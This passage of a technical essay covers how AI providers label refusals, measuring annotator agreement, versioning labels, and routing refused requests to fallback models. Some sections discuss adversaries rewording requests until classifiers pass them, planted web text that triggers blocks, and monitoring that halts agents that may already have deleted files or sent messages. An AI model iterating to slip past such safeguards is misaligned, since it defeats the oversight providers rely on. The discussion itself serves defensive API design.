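The vocabulary then needs a rule for choosing the main label when a response gives several rationales. Li and colleagues choose the rationale closest to the refusal marker, the core phrase that declines the request, such as "I cannot do this". If there is no such phrase, they choose the first rationale. Stock openings such as "As an AI" do not count as rationales. Coders can apply this rule consistently to text, but word order is a poor guide to what a caller should do. If a model replies "I can't generate images, and explicit content is against my guidelines", capability becomes the main label under this rule. An integrator who acted on that label would switch to a model that can generate images, which would probably refuse the request too.

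A more practical rule a service can use is to list first the ground that would still block the request if the caller removed the other. For the explicit image, that ground is policy. The rule applies only when the service has evidence of both grounds. A request that hits a rate limit may never reach the safety classifier. In that case, the service should report the limit without guessing what the classifier would have done.

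Von Recum and colleagues considered a category for ethical considerations but dropped it because it overlapped too much with the others. Li and colleagues used one, for refusals that appeal to harm, illegality or wrongness, and it accounted for 70% of the non-compliant responses. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% cited a lack of capacity. Von Recum and colleagues wanted to know which limit a request had run into, while Li and colleagues wanted to know how the response justified non-compliance and whom it blamed. An integrator gains little from knowing whether a refusal cited a rule or a moral principle, so a service can put both under "policy".

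The other decision is what evidence a label should require. Whoever assigns the label should be able to check that evidence. Von Recum and colleagues had one category for facts newer than the model's training data and another for older facts missing from it. Annotators often confused the two because they could not see the training data.

### Testing the definitions with Cohen's kappa

Before publishing a vocabulary, its designers can give the same refusals to two people, have them apply the definitions separately, and compare the results. Simple percentage agreement flatters the definitions, because two people who guessed would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

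*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose annotators A and B sort 200 refusals into "policy" and "capability":

| | B: policy | B: capability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: policy | 120 | 20 | 140 |
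| A: capability | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

A and B agree on 170 of the 200, so *P*ₒ is 0.85. A chose "policy" 70% of the time and B 65%, so by chance both would choose it in 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455 of cases. Both would choose "capability" in 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105 of cases. The sum, *P*ₑ, is 0.56, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.66.

This might be good enough for a research dataset, but it is a warning sign for a published label. If one company drew the line where A does and another where B does, they would report policy shares of 70% and 65% on identical traffic, and an auditor could mistake the gap for a difference in strictness.

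The table also shows that the definition of "capability" is the weaker one, since both annotators chose it for only 50 of the 80 refusals that at least one of them labeled that way. Most of the disagreements are the 20 cases that A called "policy" and B called "capability". Perhaps these are replies such as "I'm not able to look up that person's address", where A saw a privacy rule and B a missing search tool. The designers could add that a statement of inability counts as "capability" unless the reply also cites a rule. If both annotators then put all 20 under "capability", agreement would rise to 95% and kappa to about 0.89. The designers should test the new rule on fresh examples, because it was written to fit these 20.

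Kappa can be misleadingly low when most cases have the same label. If A and B again agree on 170 of 200 cases, but on 165 "policy" cases and only 5 "capability" cases, with 15 disagreements each way, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa falls to about 0.17. Tang and colleagues reported percentage agreement for this reason. But percentage agreement can look high when much of it could be due to chance. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a language model and human annotators checked records of failed agent runs against 17 error codes. They agreed on 88.0% of the yes-or-no decisions, but kappa was only 0.54, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. Designers should publish both figures and the table of counts.

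Published agreement figures vary widely. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 1.0 for the rationale, from two annotators and 100 responses. Both annotators had co-written the paper and been through three rounds of pilot coding, in which they discussed disagreements and revised the rules. Outsiders who saw only the finished definitions would probably agree less. Von Recum and colleagues had four people label 501 refusals, and agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.42 to 0.59 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows several labels per item. The researchers had deliberately chosen unusual examples, and many of the refusals gave no clear reason, so agreement might be higher on ordinary traffic.

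A language model can take the place of the second annotator, but its agreement with a person does not measure agreement between people. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 between human and model labels, calculated before anyone reconciled the differences, and treats them only as auxiliary evidence. To check agreement between people, a second annotator labelled a sample without seeing the earlier labels. Two models may also disagree. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled agents' failures on six kinds of task, and kappa for the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. A provider that uses a model to label refusals should therefore test it on each kind of traffic it will handle.

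### How many categories

Two cases usually need separate categories only if someone would respond to them differently. A rate limit and an exhausted spending cap should have separate labels because waiting a minute fixes only the first. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that some users may want to merge their categories for missing information. An integrator who can supply a missing file has little use for four categories that distinguish why the model lacks a fact.

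A more detailed set of categories also makes errors more likely, because there are more boundaries to get wrong. The language model that Li and colleagues used as a judge matched the human label in 93.5% of cases when choosing among four rationales. The best language model that von Recum and colleagues tested in 2024 matched the majority of annotators only 52% of the time across 16 categories. The models and examples in the two studies differ too much for a clean comparison.

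Rarity alone is a weak reason to merge one category into another. Tang and colleagues merged "inconsistent instruction" into a broader category because it made up 0.11% of cases and overlapped with a neighbouring category, which seems right. The refusals that von Recum and colleagues gathered from public datasets included none about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. A provider might see few such refusals in a month and still need to count them separately.

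### Policing the catch-all

Every vocabulary needs a catch-all category, since some outcomes will fit nothing else. Without one, labelers have to force odd cases into the nearest named category, which distorts its count. But the catch-all can become the easy choice. Suppose a service records 1,000 refusals a month, 200 of them under "other", and then introduces a restriction that causes 100 more. If no named category fits the new refusals, "other" grows by half while every named category stays the same. An auditor can see that something changed, but not what. Shops face a similar problem when a bank declines a card with the generic reason "do not honor", because they can't tell whether to try again or ask for another card.

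A catch-all often mixes cases that need different remedies. The outcome may fit no category, which means the list has a gap. The service may lack the evidence to choose a category, which better logging would help fix. Or the provider may know the reason and prefer not to disclose it. Anthropic's empty value for refusals could plausibly cover any of these cases. Separate values for "other", "unknown" and "withheld" would at least show which problem is growing. In the coding sessions, "cannot determine" was most common for faulty code and inaccurate self-reports, at nearly half of each. The causes of those problems tend to lie in project files and program states that the chat log omits, so rewriting the definitions would not have reduced that share.

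A category whose name sounds like a finding can also be a catch-all. Tang and colleagues attribute 36.49% of episodes to "instruction-following failure", which they mark as residual in their table. Together with "cannot determine", it accounts for about 60% of all the causes they assigned. An engineer learns little more from the label than that the agent received a clear instruction and did not follow it.

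Providers can keep catch-alls small by reviewing them regularly. Tang and colleagues read ten examples from every subcategory in each round of revision and paid particular attention to the catch-alls. A provider could do the same each month, publish the catch-all's share, and set a ceiling above which it must investigate. When similar cases keps appearing in the sample, the provider should define a new category for them. The ceiling should trigger a review rather than serve as a quota, since staff who must get "other" below 5% can do so by mislabelling cases.

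### Detail and people who probe safeguards

Li and colleagues acknowledge that describing refusal strategies in detail could help adversaries understand how models decline unsafe requests. They say they reduced this risk by studying how refusals are framed and leaving out how safety systems work internally, but they do not measure the risk.

How much a label reveals depends on what it adds to the refusal. Someone testing a safeguard already sees whether each attempt got through and usually knows what the request was about, so a broad value such as `cyber` reveals little. The rule number, the classifier score or the passage that triggered the refusal would reveal far more, because the person could use it to see whether each change brought the request closer to passing. An honest integrator can choose a fallback without any of these details.

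A reasonable default is to publish the outcome, the component and the broad policy area, and to keep rules, scores and thresholds private. In the most dangerous areas, a provider may decide that even the policy area reveals too much and report it as "withheld". Legitimate researchers then can't tell which part of their work keeps causing refusals, so the provider should offer them another way to find out, for example by giving verified customers more detail under an agreement. Even when it withholds the reason for a refusal, a provider should never disguise the refusal as a server fault. That would cause honest integrators to retry pointlessly and make the error counts inaccurate, and it probably wouldn't fool a determined attacker for long.

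### A model vocabulary

The twelve labels below follow these principles. Each covers a distinct obstacle with its own usual remedy. A response that ends normally and delivers what the user asked for needs no label.

| Label | When it applies | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| `refused_policy` | The provider's rules on content or use forbid the request | Change the request or use a permitted fallback |
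| `refused_operator` | The integrator's own instructions or filters forbid it | Review those settings |
| `refused_access` | The account or user lacks permission, whatever the content | Apply for access or contact the provider |
| `refused_other` | The service declined on another ground | Keep the case for review |
| `error_input` | The request is malformed or too long, or its key is invalid | Correct the request |
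| `error_unsupported` | The task needs a skill, format or piece of information that the service lacks | Supply what is missing or use another service |
| `error_rate` | The customer sent too much in a short time | Wait |
| `error_quota` | A spending or usage allowance has run out | Raise the allowance or wait for renewal |
| `error_truncated` | A limit on length or steps cut the work short | Continue or shorten the task |
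| `error_tool` | A tool failed and the task could not go on | Repair the tool |
| `error_server` | The service broke down, timed out or was overloaded | Try again later |
| `error_other` | The request failed in another way | Keep the case for review |

There are two catch-alls so that even an unclassified case still counts as either a refusal or an error.

Four companion fields hold the remaining information. `decided_by` names the component that made the decision, such as the model, a safety classifier or an account check. `delivered` records whether the user got none, part or all of the requested output. `policy_area` holds a public hazard code, a local value, "unknown" or "withheld", and stays empty unless the label is `refused_policy`. `secondary` holds a second label from the same list. When the model writes a refusal, either the model or a separate grader has to supply the label. The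 label then records the stated reason, which may differ from the true cause.

The question about the memory bug is coded `refused_policy`, with a safety classifier as the decider, `cyber` as the policy area and nothing delivered. If the fallback model is also over its rate limit, `error_rate` goes in the secondary field so the integrator can see that waiting might help. A request from a customer OpenAI has suspended is coded `refused_access`, even if the request is harmless. GPT-5's reply about the firework charge was hard to classify as a refusal or an answer. It is coded `refused_policy` with nothing delivered, because the user asked for figures and the reply offered other help but no figures.

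## Changing the categories without breaking comparisons

A provider that reviews its catch-all category every month will eventually want to add a label, and a label that looked clear at launch may turn out to cover too much. Each change makes new responses easier to interpret but harder to compare with old records. Web engineers and statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades, and AI providers can borrow most of their rules. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and APIs use to exchange requests and responses, has had numeric status codes since the 1990s, and statistical offices have kept counting causes of death through ten revisions of the same classification.

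### Retiring labels

A provider should never give a retired label a new meaning, because old records and old code still contain it. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current internet standard for HTTP, keeps status code 306 reserved although nobody uses it any more. It also reserves 418, which began as an April Fools' joke but has been implemented by too many programmers to be used seriously. HTTP has only a hundred possible codes in each class, while an AI service's labels can be any string, so an AI service has even less reason to reuse them.

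*Guidelines for Writing an IANA Considerations Section in RFCs* (RFC 8126; Cotton, Leiba and Narten, 2017) covers the registries where the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) records the codes that internet standards use. It warns that reclaiming a code for reuse can break systems that still rely on it, and that finding out how many do is very hard. An AI provider has the same problem because it can't see its customers' dashboards or stored logs.

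If a label proves ambiguous, adding a new one is usually safer than changing the old one. HTTP's code 302 tells a browser to look for a page at another address. Many early browsers changed the request from POST (sending data) to GET (fetching a page) when they followed it, which the standard did not allow. Later versions of the standard added 303 for redirects that switch to GET and 307 for redirects that must keep the original method. The standard still includes 302, with a note about its history.

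A provider should introduce the new label before removing the old one, so that integrators have time to switch. Anthropic did something similar when its Files API left beta on August 19, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests that still send the old beta header get the previous response format, and requests without it get the new one. For refusals, a provider could return the old and new labels in separate fields for a few months.

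The provider should also publish the date on which the old label will stop. Anthropic does this for models, and announced on September 30 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Labels need the warning even more, because a request to a retired model returns an error that a developer will notice, whereas a retired label stops arriving without any error. The dashboard then shows zero refusals in that category, which a developer could easily mistake for a real drop.

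### Labels a program does not recognise

Under RFC 9110, a program doesn't have to know every HTTP status code, but it must understand the class given by the first digit. It treats an unknown code as the general code for that class. For example, it can handle 471, which has no definition, as 400, because codes starting with 4 are for mistakes by the sender. Engineers can therefore add codes without breaking existing programs.

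The twelve-label vocabulary proposed above can work the same way, because each label starts with `refused_` or `error_`. A program that receives an unfamiliar `refused_` label should treat it as `refused_other`, and an unfamiliar `error_` label as `error_other`. It should still log the original string, so that people can later work out when the new label first appeared and how often it occurred.

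Anthropic's labels have two levels, and Bricken and colleagues told integrators to base decisions on `stop_reason` and treat missing details as a generic refusal. A program that followed this advice would have handled a new category, but one that accepted only the three categories in their guide could have failed within days, because Anthropic was already adding a fourth.

*Problem Details for HTTP APIs* (Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, 2023), or RFC 9457, defines a standard format for error messages. Programs recognise each type of problem by a web-style identifier. A separate field holds an explanation for people, which programs should not parse. Programs must also ignore any additional fields they don't recognise, so a provider can add detail later. Organisations can create identifiers under their own domain names, so two providers can each define a problem called "cyber" without confusion.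 RFC 9457 is mainly for error responses, so Anthropic would have to adapt it for classifier refusals, which arrive in successful responses, but the identifiers would work equally well there.

The scheme also needs a rule for who may add a label. RFC 8126 describes ten policies for registries, from private use, where anyone may use a value without registering it, to standards action, which requires a formal internet standard. In between is expert review, where a designated expert checks each request. A registry can apply different policies to different ranges of values. An AI provider could likewise require formal review for new outcomes, since every integrator's code depends on them, and let a small team approve new policy areas. Gateways and integrators could have their own prefix for private labels. If the rules are too strict everywhere, staff will put new cases under existing labels to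 avoid the paperwork, and the meanings of those labels will change without any record.

### Anthropic's refusal categories in 2026

Anthropic's refusal categories changed several times in 2026, and not all of the changes have a published date. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation showed refusals without a category. Developers got the `stop_details` field, which holds the category, about eight weeks before Anthropic publicly documented it. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the company added the field to its TypeScript software kit on April 1, and the reference page for its Ruby kit also described the field that month. The release notes date the public documentation to May 28. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), an edition of the notes from early June, has the same entry, so Anthropic did not add the entry much later.

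| Date in 2026 | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April 1 | `stop_details` added to the TypeScript kit | Software changelog |
| May 28 | Field publicly documented, with `cyber`, `bio` and null | Release notes |
| June 2 | No charge for refusals before any output | Release notes |
| June 9 | `reasoning_extraction` added | Release notes |
| June 9 | `frontier_llm` added to the Python kit | The kit's release notes |
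| July 24 | Category can determine the fallback model | Release notes |
| September 24 | Charges resume in three categories | Release notes |
| October 21 | New API version, with no refusal change listed | Release notes |
| Between June 16 and November 24 | `general_harms` added | Two versions of the page on refusals |

Anthropic's main release notes have no entry for the introduction of `frontier_llm`. The date comes from the Python kit's release notes, which list the new category as a bug fix and are reproduced in PulseAugur's *Anthropic updates Claude Code with enhanced background sessions and bug fixes*. Anthropic published the guide by Bricken and colleagues on the day it launched Claude Fable 5. The guide listed only `cyber`, `bio` and `reasoning_extraction`.

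A day later, Anthropic announced that it would make refusals under `frontier_llm` visible. Until then, it had identified requests aimed at developing frontier models and limited the model's effectiveness without telling the user (Willison, 2026). Under the new policy, flagged requests would visibly fall back to the older Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for the refusal (Fortune, 2026). A chart of `frontier_llm` refusals would therefore rise from zero in June and appear to show a new restriction, although Anthropic had only begun to disclose an existing one.

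The introduction date of `general_harms` is the hardest to establish. Anthropic's page on refusals listed four categories on June 16 and five by November 24, and no release note records the addition. An integrator that needs a more precise date would have to search its own logs for the first response with that value, which would show only that the label was introduced by then.

API version 2026-10-21 added no refusal labels and does not seem to have changed refusal handling, since the example refusal response is identical in June and November. Anthropic said in September 2025 that future API versions would unify its handling of refusals, but refusals written by the model still arrive as ordinary text. The API version is also a poor guide to which categories to expect, because Anthropic added `reasoning_extraction` and `frontier_llm` while the version stayed at 2023-06-01.

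The definitions are as hard to date as the labels. Anthropic described `reasoning_extraction` in three ways within eight days. In the release notes, it covered requests blocked under terms against reverse engineering or duplicating the model's outputs. In the guide, it covered attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking, and on the June 16 page, it covered requests to reproduce internal reasoning in the answer. All three may refer to the same classifier, but they describe different sets of requests. For example, a person could ask for a scratchpad in the answer without intending to duplicate anything.

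A provider can avoid most of this confusion by dating every definition and keeping the old ones online. It could also include the vocabulary's date in each response. An integrator who finds `bio` in a log from June could then look up what it meant at the time.

### Four changes that look alike

Suppose a provider records 1,000 refusals in March, 400 of them labelled `cyber`, and only 320 `cyber` refusals in April. At least four changes could explain the fall.

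| Change | What happened to the other 80 | Total refusals in April |
|---|---|---|
| A new label | Refusals about phishing emails now have the label `fraud` | 1,000 |
| A redefined label | `cyber` now covers only working attack code, so refused explanations go under "other" | 1,000 |
| A retuned classifier | The service now answers these requests | 920 |
| A change in what the label triggers | Customers no longer send these requests | 920 |

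If the total is still 1,000, the service probably refuses as much as before and only the labels have changed. If the total has dropped to 920, the number of requests helps to show why. The number of requests stays the same if a retuned classifier lets 80 more through, and drops by 80 if customers stop sending them. `cyber` falls from 40% of refusals to 32% in the first two rows and to about 35% in the others, so a reader who sees only percentages will have trouble telling these cases apart.

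New labels and redefined labels overlap more than the table suggests. If a vocabulary has a catch-all, every outcome already has a label, so adding a label for familiar cases always moves them out of an old one. When Anthropic introduced `general_harms`, some refusals given that label may previously have been labeled null. Others may have come from new classifiers that blocked requests the service used to answer, which would mean Claude became stricter. The published record doesn't show which happened.

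The `bio` label may have been redefined. In their guide, Bricken and colleagues described it as firing on biology and life-sciences content, including lab methods and molecular mechanisms. A week later, in November, Anthropic defined it on its page as covering requests that could enable biological harm. A harmless question about how a protein folds fits the guide's description but not the page's definition, although Anthropic warns there that beneficial work can also trigger the category. Anthropic may have changed only the wording, but a researcher who labels old refusals using the November definition could get different totals from one who uses the guide.

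Retuning is the least visible of the four changes. Bricken and colleagues wrote that the safeguards on Fable 5 were deliberately conservative and that Anthropic would keep reducing false positives after launch. A fall in `cyber` refusals over the summer could therefore mean fewer false positives rather than fewer dangerous requests or weaker protection. The refusal response has no field for the classifier's version, so integrators can't tell from their logs when a retuning happened. Adding a version number would let auditors split their counts at the right date without revealing anything about the threshold.

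Billing changes can alter refusal counts even if the labels and classifiers stay the same. On June 2, Anthropic stopped charging for requests that Claude refused before producing any output. On September 24, it resumed charging for such refusals in `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction`, where it said it measured low volumes of false positives. For example, an integrator's software might automatically resend every refused request once. If Claude refuses 75 requests under `bio` and refuses each retry too, the log contains 150 refusals. If the integrator removes the automatic retry once each attempt costs money, the count falls to 75, even though users sent the same requests and got the same result.

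Someone who estimated refusals from invoices would see the opposite, because early `bio` refusals would go from zero to 75 when the charges resumed. Rate limits could shift the figures as well. In June, early refusals did not count against a customer's limits, but by November Anthropic was counting them. That change alone could cause more rate-limit errors for a customer close to its limit.

A label is also harder to correct when it determines the price or the fallback model. Since July 24, integrators have been able to let Anthropic choose the fallback model according to the refusal category, and some categories have no recommended fallback. If Anthropic moved a group of requests from `cyber` to `bio`, customers could be charged for refusals that used to be free, and some might get an answer from a different model or no answer. The provider should announce such a move as a service change,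 with the same notice it would give for a price rise.

Counts can also change when the software used to measure them changes. An update to the TypeScript kit on May 27 fixed a bug that apparently dropped `stop_details` when the kit assembled a streamed response. An integrator who installed it might have started seeing categories for the first time. Anthropic's page on refusals covered only Fable 5 in June and six models by November, so the company's total for any category could rise just because more models had classifiers. Access to Fable 5 was also interrupted until July 1, which makes June a poor baseline.

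Another change affects requests that a second model answered. In June, Anthropic's marker in these responses named the two models but not the reason for the switch. By November, the marker also included the category of the original refusal. An integrator who counts refusal categories in successful fallbacks would find none in the June logs, however many refusals there were.

### Dual coding

When a provider knows that a definition will change, it can measure the effect by labelling one sample of refusals under both versions. Statisticians call this dual coding. The United States used it when it moved its death statistics from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10) in 1999. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD-9 and ICD-10*, took a large sample of deaths from 1996 that already had ICD-9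 codes and classified them again under ICD-10. For each cause, they divided the new count by the old one to get a comparability ratio:

*C* = *N*ₙₑ𝓌 / *N*ₒₗ𝒹

A ratio of 1 means the change had no net effect on the count. For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was about 0.70, largely because ICD-10's rules more often treat pneumonia as a consequence of another disease and assign the death to that disease. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from about 91,900 in 1998 to 63,700 in 1999, a drop of roughly 31%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by 0.70 gives about 64,000, so almost the whole drop came from the new rules. For Alzheimer's disease the ratio was about 1.55, so an unadjusted chart would have shown a sudden, large rise in deaths because of the new rules.

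The same method works for refusals. Suppose a provider adds the label `fraud` and narrows `cyber` accordingly. Before the switch, it labels 1,000 randomly chosen refusals under both the old and new rules.

| Old label | New `cyber` | New `bio` | New `fraud` | New "other" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | 310 | 0 | 80 | 10 | 400 |
| `bio` | 0 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| "other" | 10 | 0 | 60 | 380 | 450 |
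| Total | 320 | 150 | 140 | 390 | 1,000 |

There are 400 `cyber` refusals under the old rules and 320 under the new ones, a ratio of 0.80. Six months later, 360 of every 1,000 refusals are `cyber` under the new rules. The provider divides 360 by 0.80 to convert it to the old scale, which gives 450. On a like-for-like basis, `cyber` refusals have risen by 12.5%, whereas comparing 360 directly with the original 400 would show a 10% fall.

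The ratio comes from a sample, so it has a margin of error. If *b* is the number of refusals that were `cyber` only under the old rules and *c* the number that are `cyber` only under the new ones, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

√((*b* + *c*) / (*N*ₒₗ𝒹 × *N*ₙₑ𝓌))

Here *b* is 90 and *c* is 10, which gives a standard error of 0.028 and a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0.76 to 0.85. The later figure of 360 corresponds to between 426 and 475 on the old scale, so the rise is probably real. With a sample of only 100 refusals in the same proportions, the range would be 378 to 535, and the provider couldn't tell whether `cyber` refusals had risen or fallen.

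The conversion also assumes that the mix of cases stays the same, because dividing by 0.80 treats phishing refusals as if they had grown along with the rest of the old `cyber` category. The provider can check this assumption because it now counts `fraud` separately. Suppose `fraud` is still at 140 six months later and "other" has dropped to 350. In the sample, 310 of the 320 refusals in the new `cyber` category came from the old `cyber` category, as did 80 of the 140 under `fraud` and 10 of the 390 under "other". Applying those shares to the later counts gives about 438 on the old scale instead of 450. The difference is small here, but it would grow if phishing became much more or less common. The provider should repeat the exercise periodically while it still has people who can apply the old rules.

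The table of counts can also serve as the crosswalk between the two versions. A crosswalk that mapped `fraud` back to `cyber` would be wrong for 60 of the 140 `fraud` refusals, which used to be under "other". Publishing the counts lets readers see how many refusals each mapping would misclassify. `fraud` has no ratio because the label did not exist before, so its series has to start on the day the provider introduced it.

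Only someone with the original requests can relabel old refusals properly, which usually means the provider. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for its Fable models. If it deletes requests when that period ends, it would have to sample the refusals from before a category change within a month of the change, or lose the chance to relabel them. The people or models that assign the new labels shouldn't see the old ones, since they might copy them in doubtful cases and make the two versions look more alike than they are.

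To measure the effect of retuning a classifier, the provider needs to run the old and new versions on the same incoming traffic for a while, with only one of them able to stop a response. Dual coding a sample of refusals isn't enough, because the sample contains none of the requests that the old classifier let through. A change in what a label triggers is even harder to measure, because it alters which requests people send. Counting distinct requests instead of attempts removes the effect of automatic retries, but the provider can't recover the questions that customers decided not to ask. It should mark the date of the change on the chart and start a new series there.

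## Using the labels in an application

Providers can add or redefine labels at short notice, so an integrator's code should depend on as few of them as possible. When a request does not end in a normal answer, the code has to detect the outcome, choose an action, tell the user what happened and record the event. A broad label is enough for most of these steps, and only the choice of action sometimes depends on the exact category.

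### Detecting the outcome

A program should check for errors before the response starts and while it streams, then read the stop reason at the end. For Claude, it should detect a refusal by checking whether the stop reason is `refusal`, not whether a category is present, because the category can be null.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that monitors agents for signs that they have misread their instructions. When the system blocks a request before streaming begins, the API returns status 403, the type `invalid_request_error` and the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. A program that reads only the type would report a malformed request, even if the request was well formed.

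Client libraries can change how a refusal arrives. Willison (2026) announced in *llm-anthropic 0.28* that his plugin for Anthropic's models now raises a `ClaudeRefusal` exception. An exception interrupts the program, so a developer is unlikely to overlook it. But a program that retries after every exception will keep resending the refused request.

An application should base its decisions on the code or stop reason. It can show and store the explanation text but should never parse it, because the text can be null and Anthropic has already reworded it. Several wordings may also be in use at once. In June, OpenAI listed older safety messages that some models and app versions still showed.

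### Choosing an action

| What the program receives | What to do | When to give up |
|---|---|---|
| A rate limit, overload or server fault | Retry the same model after a pause | After a few attempts |
| A malformed request | Stop and correct the code | At once |
| An exhausted spending cap | Ask the person who manages the account | At once |
| A Claude refusal under `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` or `general_harms` | Use another permitted model | When no permitted model remains |
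| A Claude refusal under `reasoning_extraction` | Reword the prompt | If the new wording also fails |
| A Claude refusal with a null or unfamiliar category | Try one permitted fallback | After one attempt |
| A refusal the model wrote | Show it and let the user reword the request | When the user does |
| OpenAI's `cyber_policy` or `bio_policy` | Stop, and ask a person to check the account's access | At once |
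| OpenAI's `misalignment_policy_violation` | Stop the agent and ask a person to review its work | At once |
| An unfamiliar stop reason | Hold the answer and ask a person | At once |

An unfamiliar stop reason is riskier than an unfamiliar category because the program can't tell whether the answer is complete. An agent should not act on such an answer. For an unfamiliar error code, the HTTP status is a reasonable guide to whether to retry. The program can retry a 500-class error a few times, but should not retry a 400-class error unless the status is 429.

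A person should reword a refused request, because software that rewrites it until one version passes would look much like an attack on the safeguards. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises users with an allowed request to narrow it to a defensive or preventive purpose and leave out unnecessary detail, but warns that new wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed. The integrator's own system prompt or tool description often causes a `reasoning_extraction` refusal, and a developer can correct it once for all users.

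Retrying is also useless when OpenAI has suspended access. OpenAI refers to a seven-day period for these restrictions and directs customers who need access sooner to its support team. Before changing any prompts, the integrator should find out whether the `cyber_policy` error applies to one request, one user or the whole organisation. The `bio_policy` code in OpenAI's API reference presumably needs the same check.

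When an agent is blocked, the application has to do more than end the conversation. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring runs while the agent works, so the agent may already have deleted a file or sent a message by the time the block arrives. OpenAI therefore tells integrators to stop dispatching actions, preserve the records and have a person compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. It offers no general way to resume the conversation. OpenAI's Chat Completions API doesn't have this monitoring, and some requests to its newer Responses API produce alerts without an automatic stop. Integrators still need their own approval step for consequential actions.

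### Blocks caused by text the user never typed

A customer may ask a harmless question and still get a refusal because of something else the model read. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that Anthropic's classifiers check the latest message, files, web search results, stored memories and content from connected services. Suppose a customer asks the code-review assistant to summarise a folder, and one file is an old security report with working attack code. The assistant could receive a `cyber` refusal, and rewording the question would not remove the attack code that caused it.

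The text also stays in the conversation history, so a retry on the same model fails again, as Bricken and colleagues explain. The customer can remove the report, start a new conversation or continue with the fallback model. The integrator should record which files and search results the model had read, since the customer may not know about all of them. An outsider could plausibly interrupt the assistant's work by placing such text in a web page that the assistant retrieves.

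For this reason, the message to the customer should not accuse anyone. The assistant could display, "The AI service declined this request under its cybersecurity rules. Your question or one of the attached files may have caused this." It could then offer to continue without the files. OpenAI similarly tells users that a notice about additional checks does not by itself mean they broke its rules. When such a check delays a response, OpenAI suggests showing a loading spinner so that the customer doesn't mistake the wait for a crash.

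The log entry should hold the request ID, the time and time zone, the model requested, the model that answered, the raw labels and the message the customer saw. OpenAI's support team asks for most of these when a customer disputes a block. A short description of the task, with passwords and private data removed, also helps.

### Fallback on Claude, step by step

Anthropic leaves fallback off by default in its API. Integrators can turn it on in each request, have Anthropic's software development kit retry from their own program, or write the retry code themselves. Claude Haiku 5.5 doesn't support turning it on in the request, but it supports the other two options.

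Suppose the code-review assistant sends the question about the memory bug to Claude Fable 5.1 with the `fallbacks` setting at "default", and a classifier refuses it under `cyber`. The API looks up the model that Anthropic recommends for that category and, if there is one, sends it the same request. The integrator receives one response, which names the model that answered. Only a classifier refusal triggers the fallback. If the first model is overloaded, the integrator gets the error and has to handle it.

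The recommended model depends on the category and the model that refused. Anthropic does not publish the API's full routing for each model, but its Fable help page and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describe the routes in its own apps.

| Model that refused | `cyber` | `bio` | `frontier_llm` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model, not specified |
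| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No such classifier |

The routes differ because Anthropic sets safeguards to match each model's abilities. Opus 5 is a sensible fallback for biology requests, where its safeguards resemble those of Opus 4.8, but it has its own classifiers for offensive cybersecurity. An integrator that sent every refused request to Opus 5 would probably see many `cyber` requests refused twice. The API has no recommended fallback for `reasoning_extraction` on any model.

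Integrators can instead name up to three fallback models from those Anthropic permits. A fixed list ensures that only models the integrator has tested answer its customers, but someone has to keep it up to date. In June, the only permitted route was from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, so a list written then would not include the newer route for biology.

The response marks the handoff with a content block of type `fallback`. The `usage.iterations` record has an entry for every attempt. The model that refused appears as `message` and the last model in the chain as `fallback_message`. The `fallback_message` entry appears even if that model also refused, so a program must check the stop reason before it counts the request as answered.

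If a classifier stops Fable 5.1 partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already sent, so the answer contains text from both models. If the answer isn't streamed, the API discards the partial text and the fallback model starts again. The usual rule to discard partial output therefore applies only when no fallback model has continued it.

On the next turn, the integrator must send the `fallback` block back in the same position and drop the first model's private reasoning and any unfinished calls to the integrator's own tools from before the handoff. An unfinished call is not valid data, so a program that tried to run it would fail or, worse, act on an incomplete instruction.

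Later turns are harder to count because of what Anthropic calls sticky routing. For about an hour after a fallback, the API may send further requests in that conversation directly to the fallback model, which avoids paying for an attempt that would probably fail again. No model refuses on such a turn, so the response has no `fallback` block. It has a `fallback_message` entry but no `message` entry for the requested model. Sticky routing isn't guaranteed, so the API may try the original model again at any time.

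### How OpenAI reroutes flagged requests

Anthropic's apps fall back to another model after a block by default. They show a notice when the model changes and label the answer with the model that produced it. If users turn fallback off, a block pauses the conversation instead. OpenAI's practice has varied more between products.

In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a system in ChatGPT that moved individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to another model. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". This disclosure is weak because a user who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to ask. The Decoder reported that users had identified a dedicated model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" behind some of the answers.

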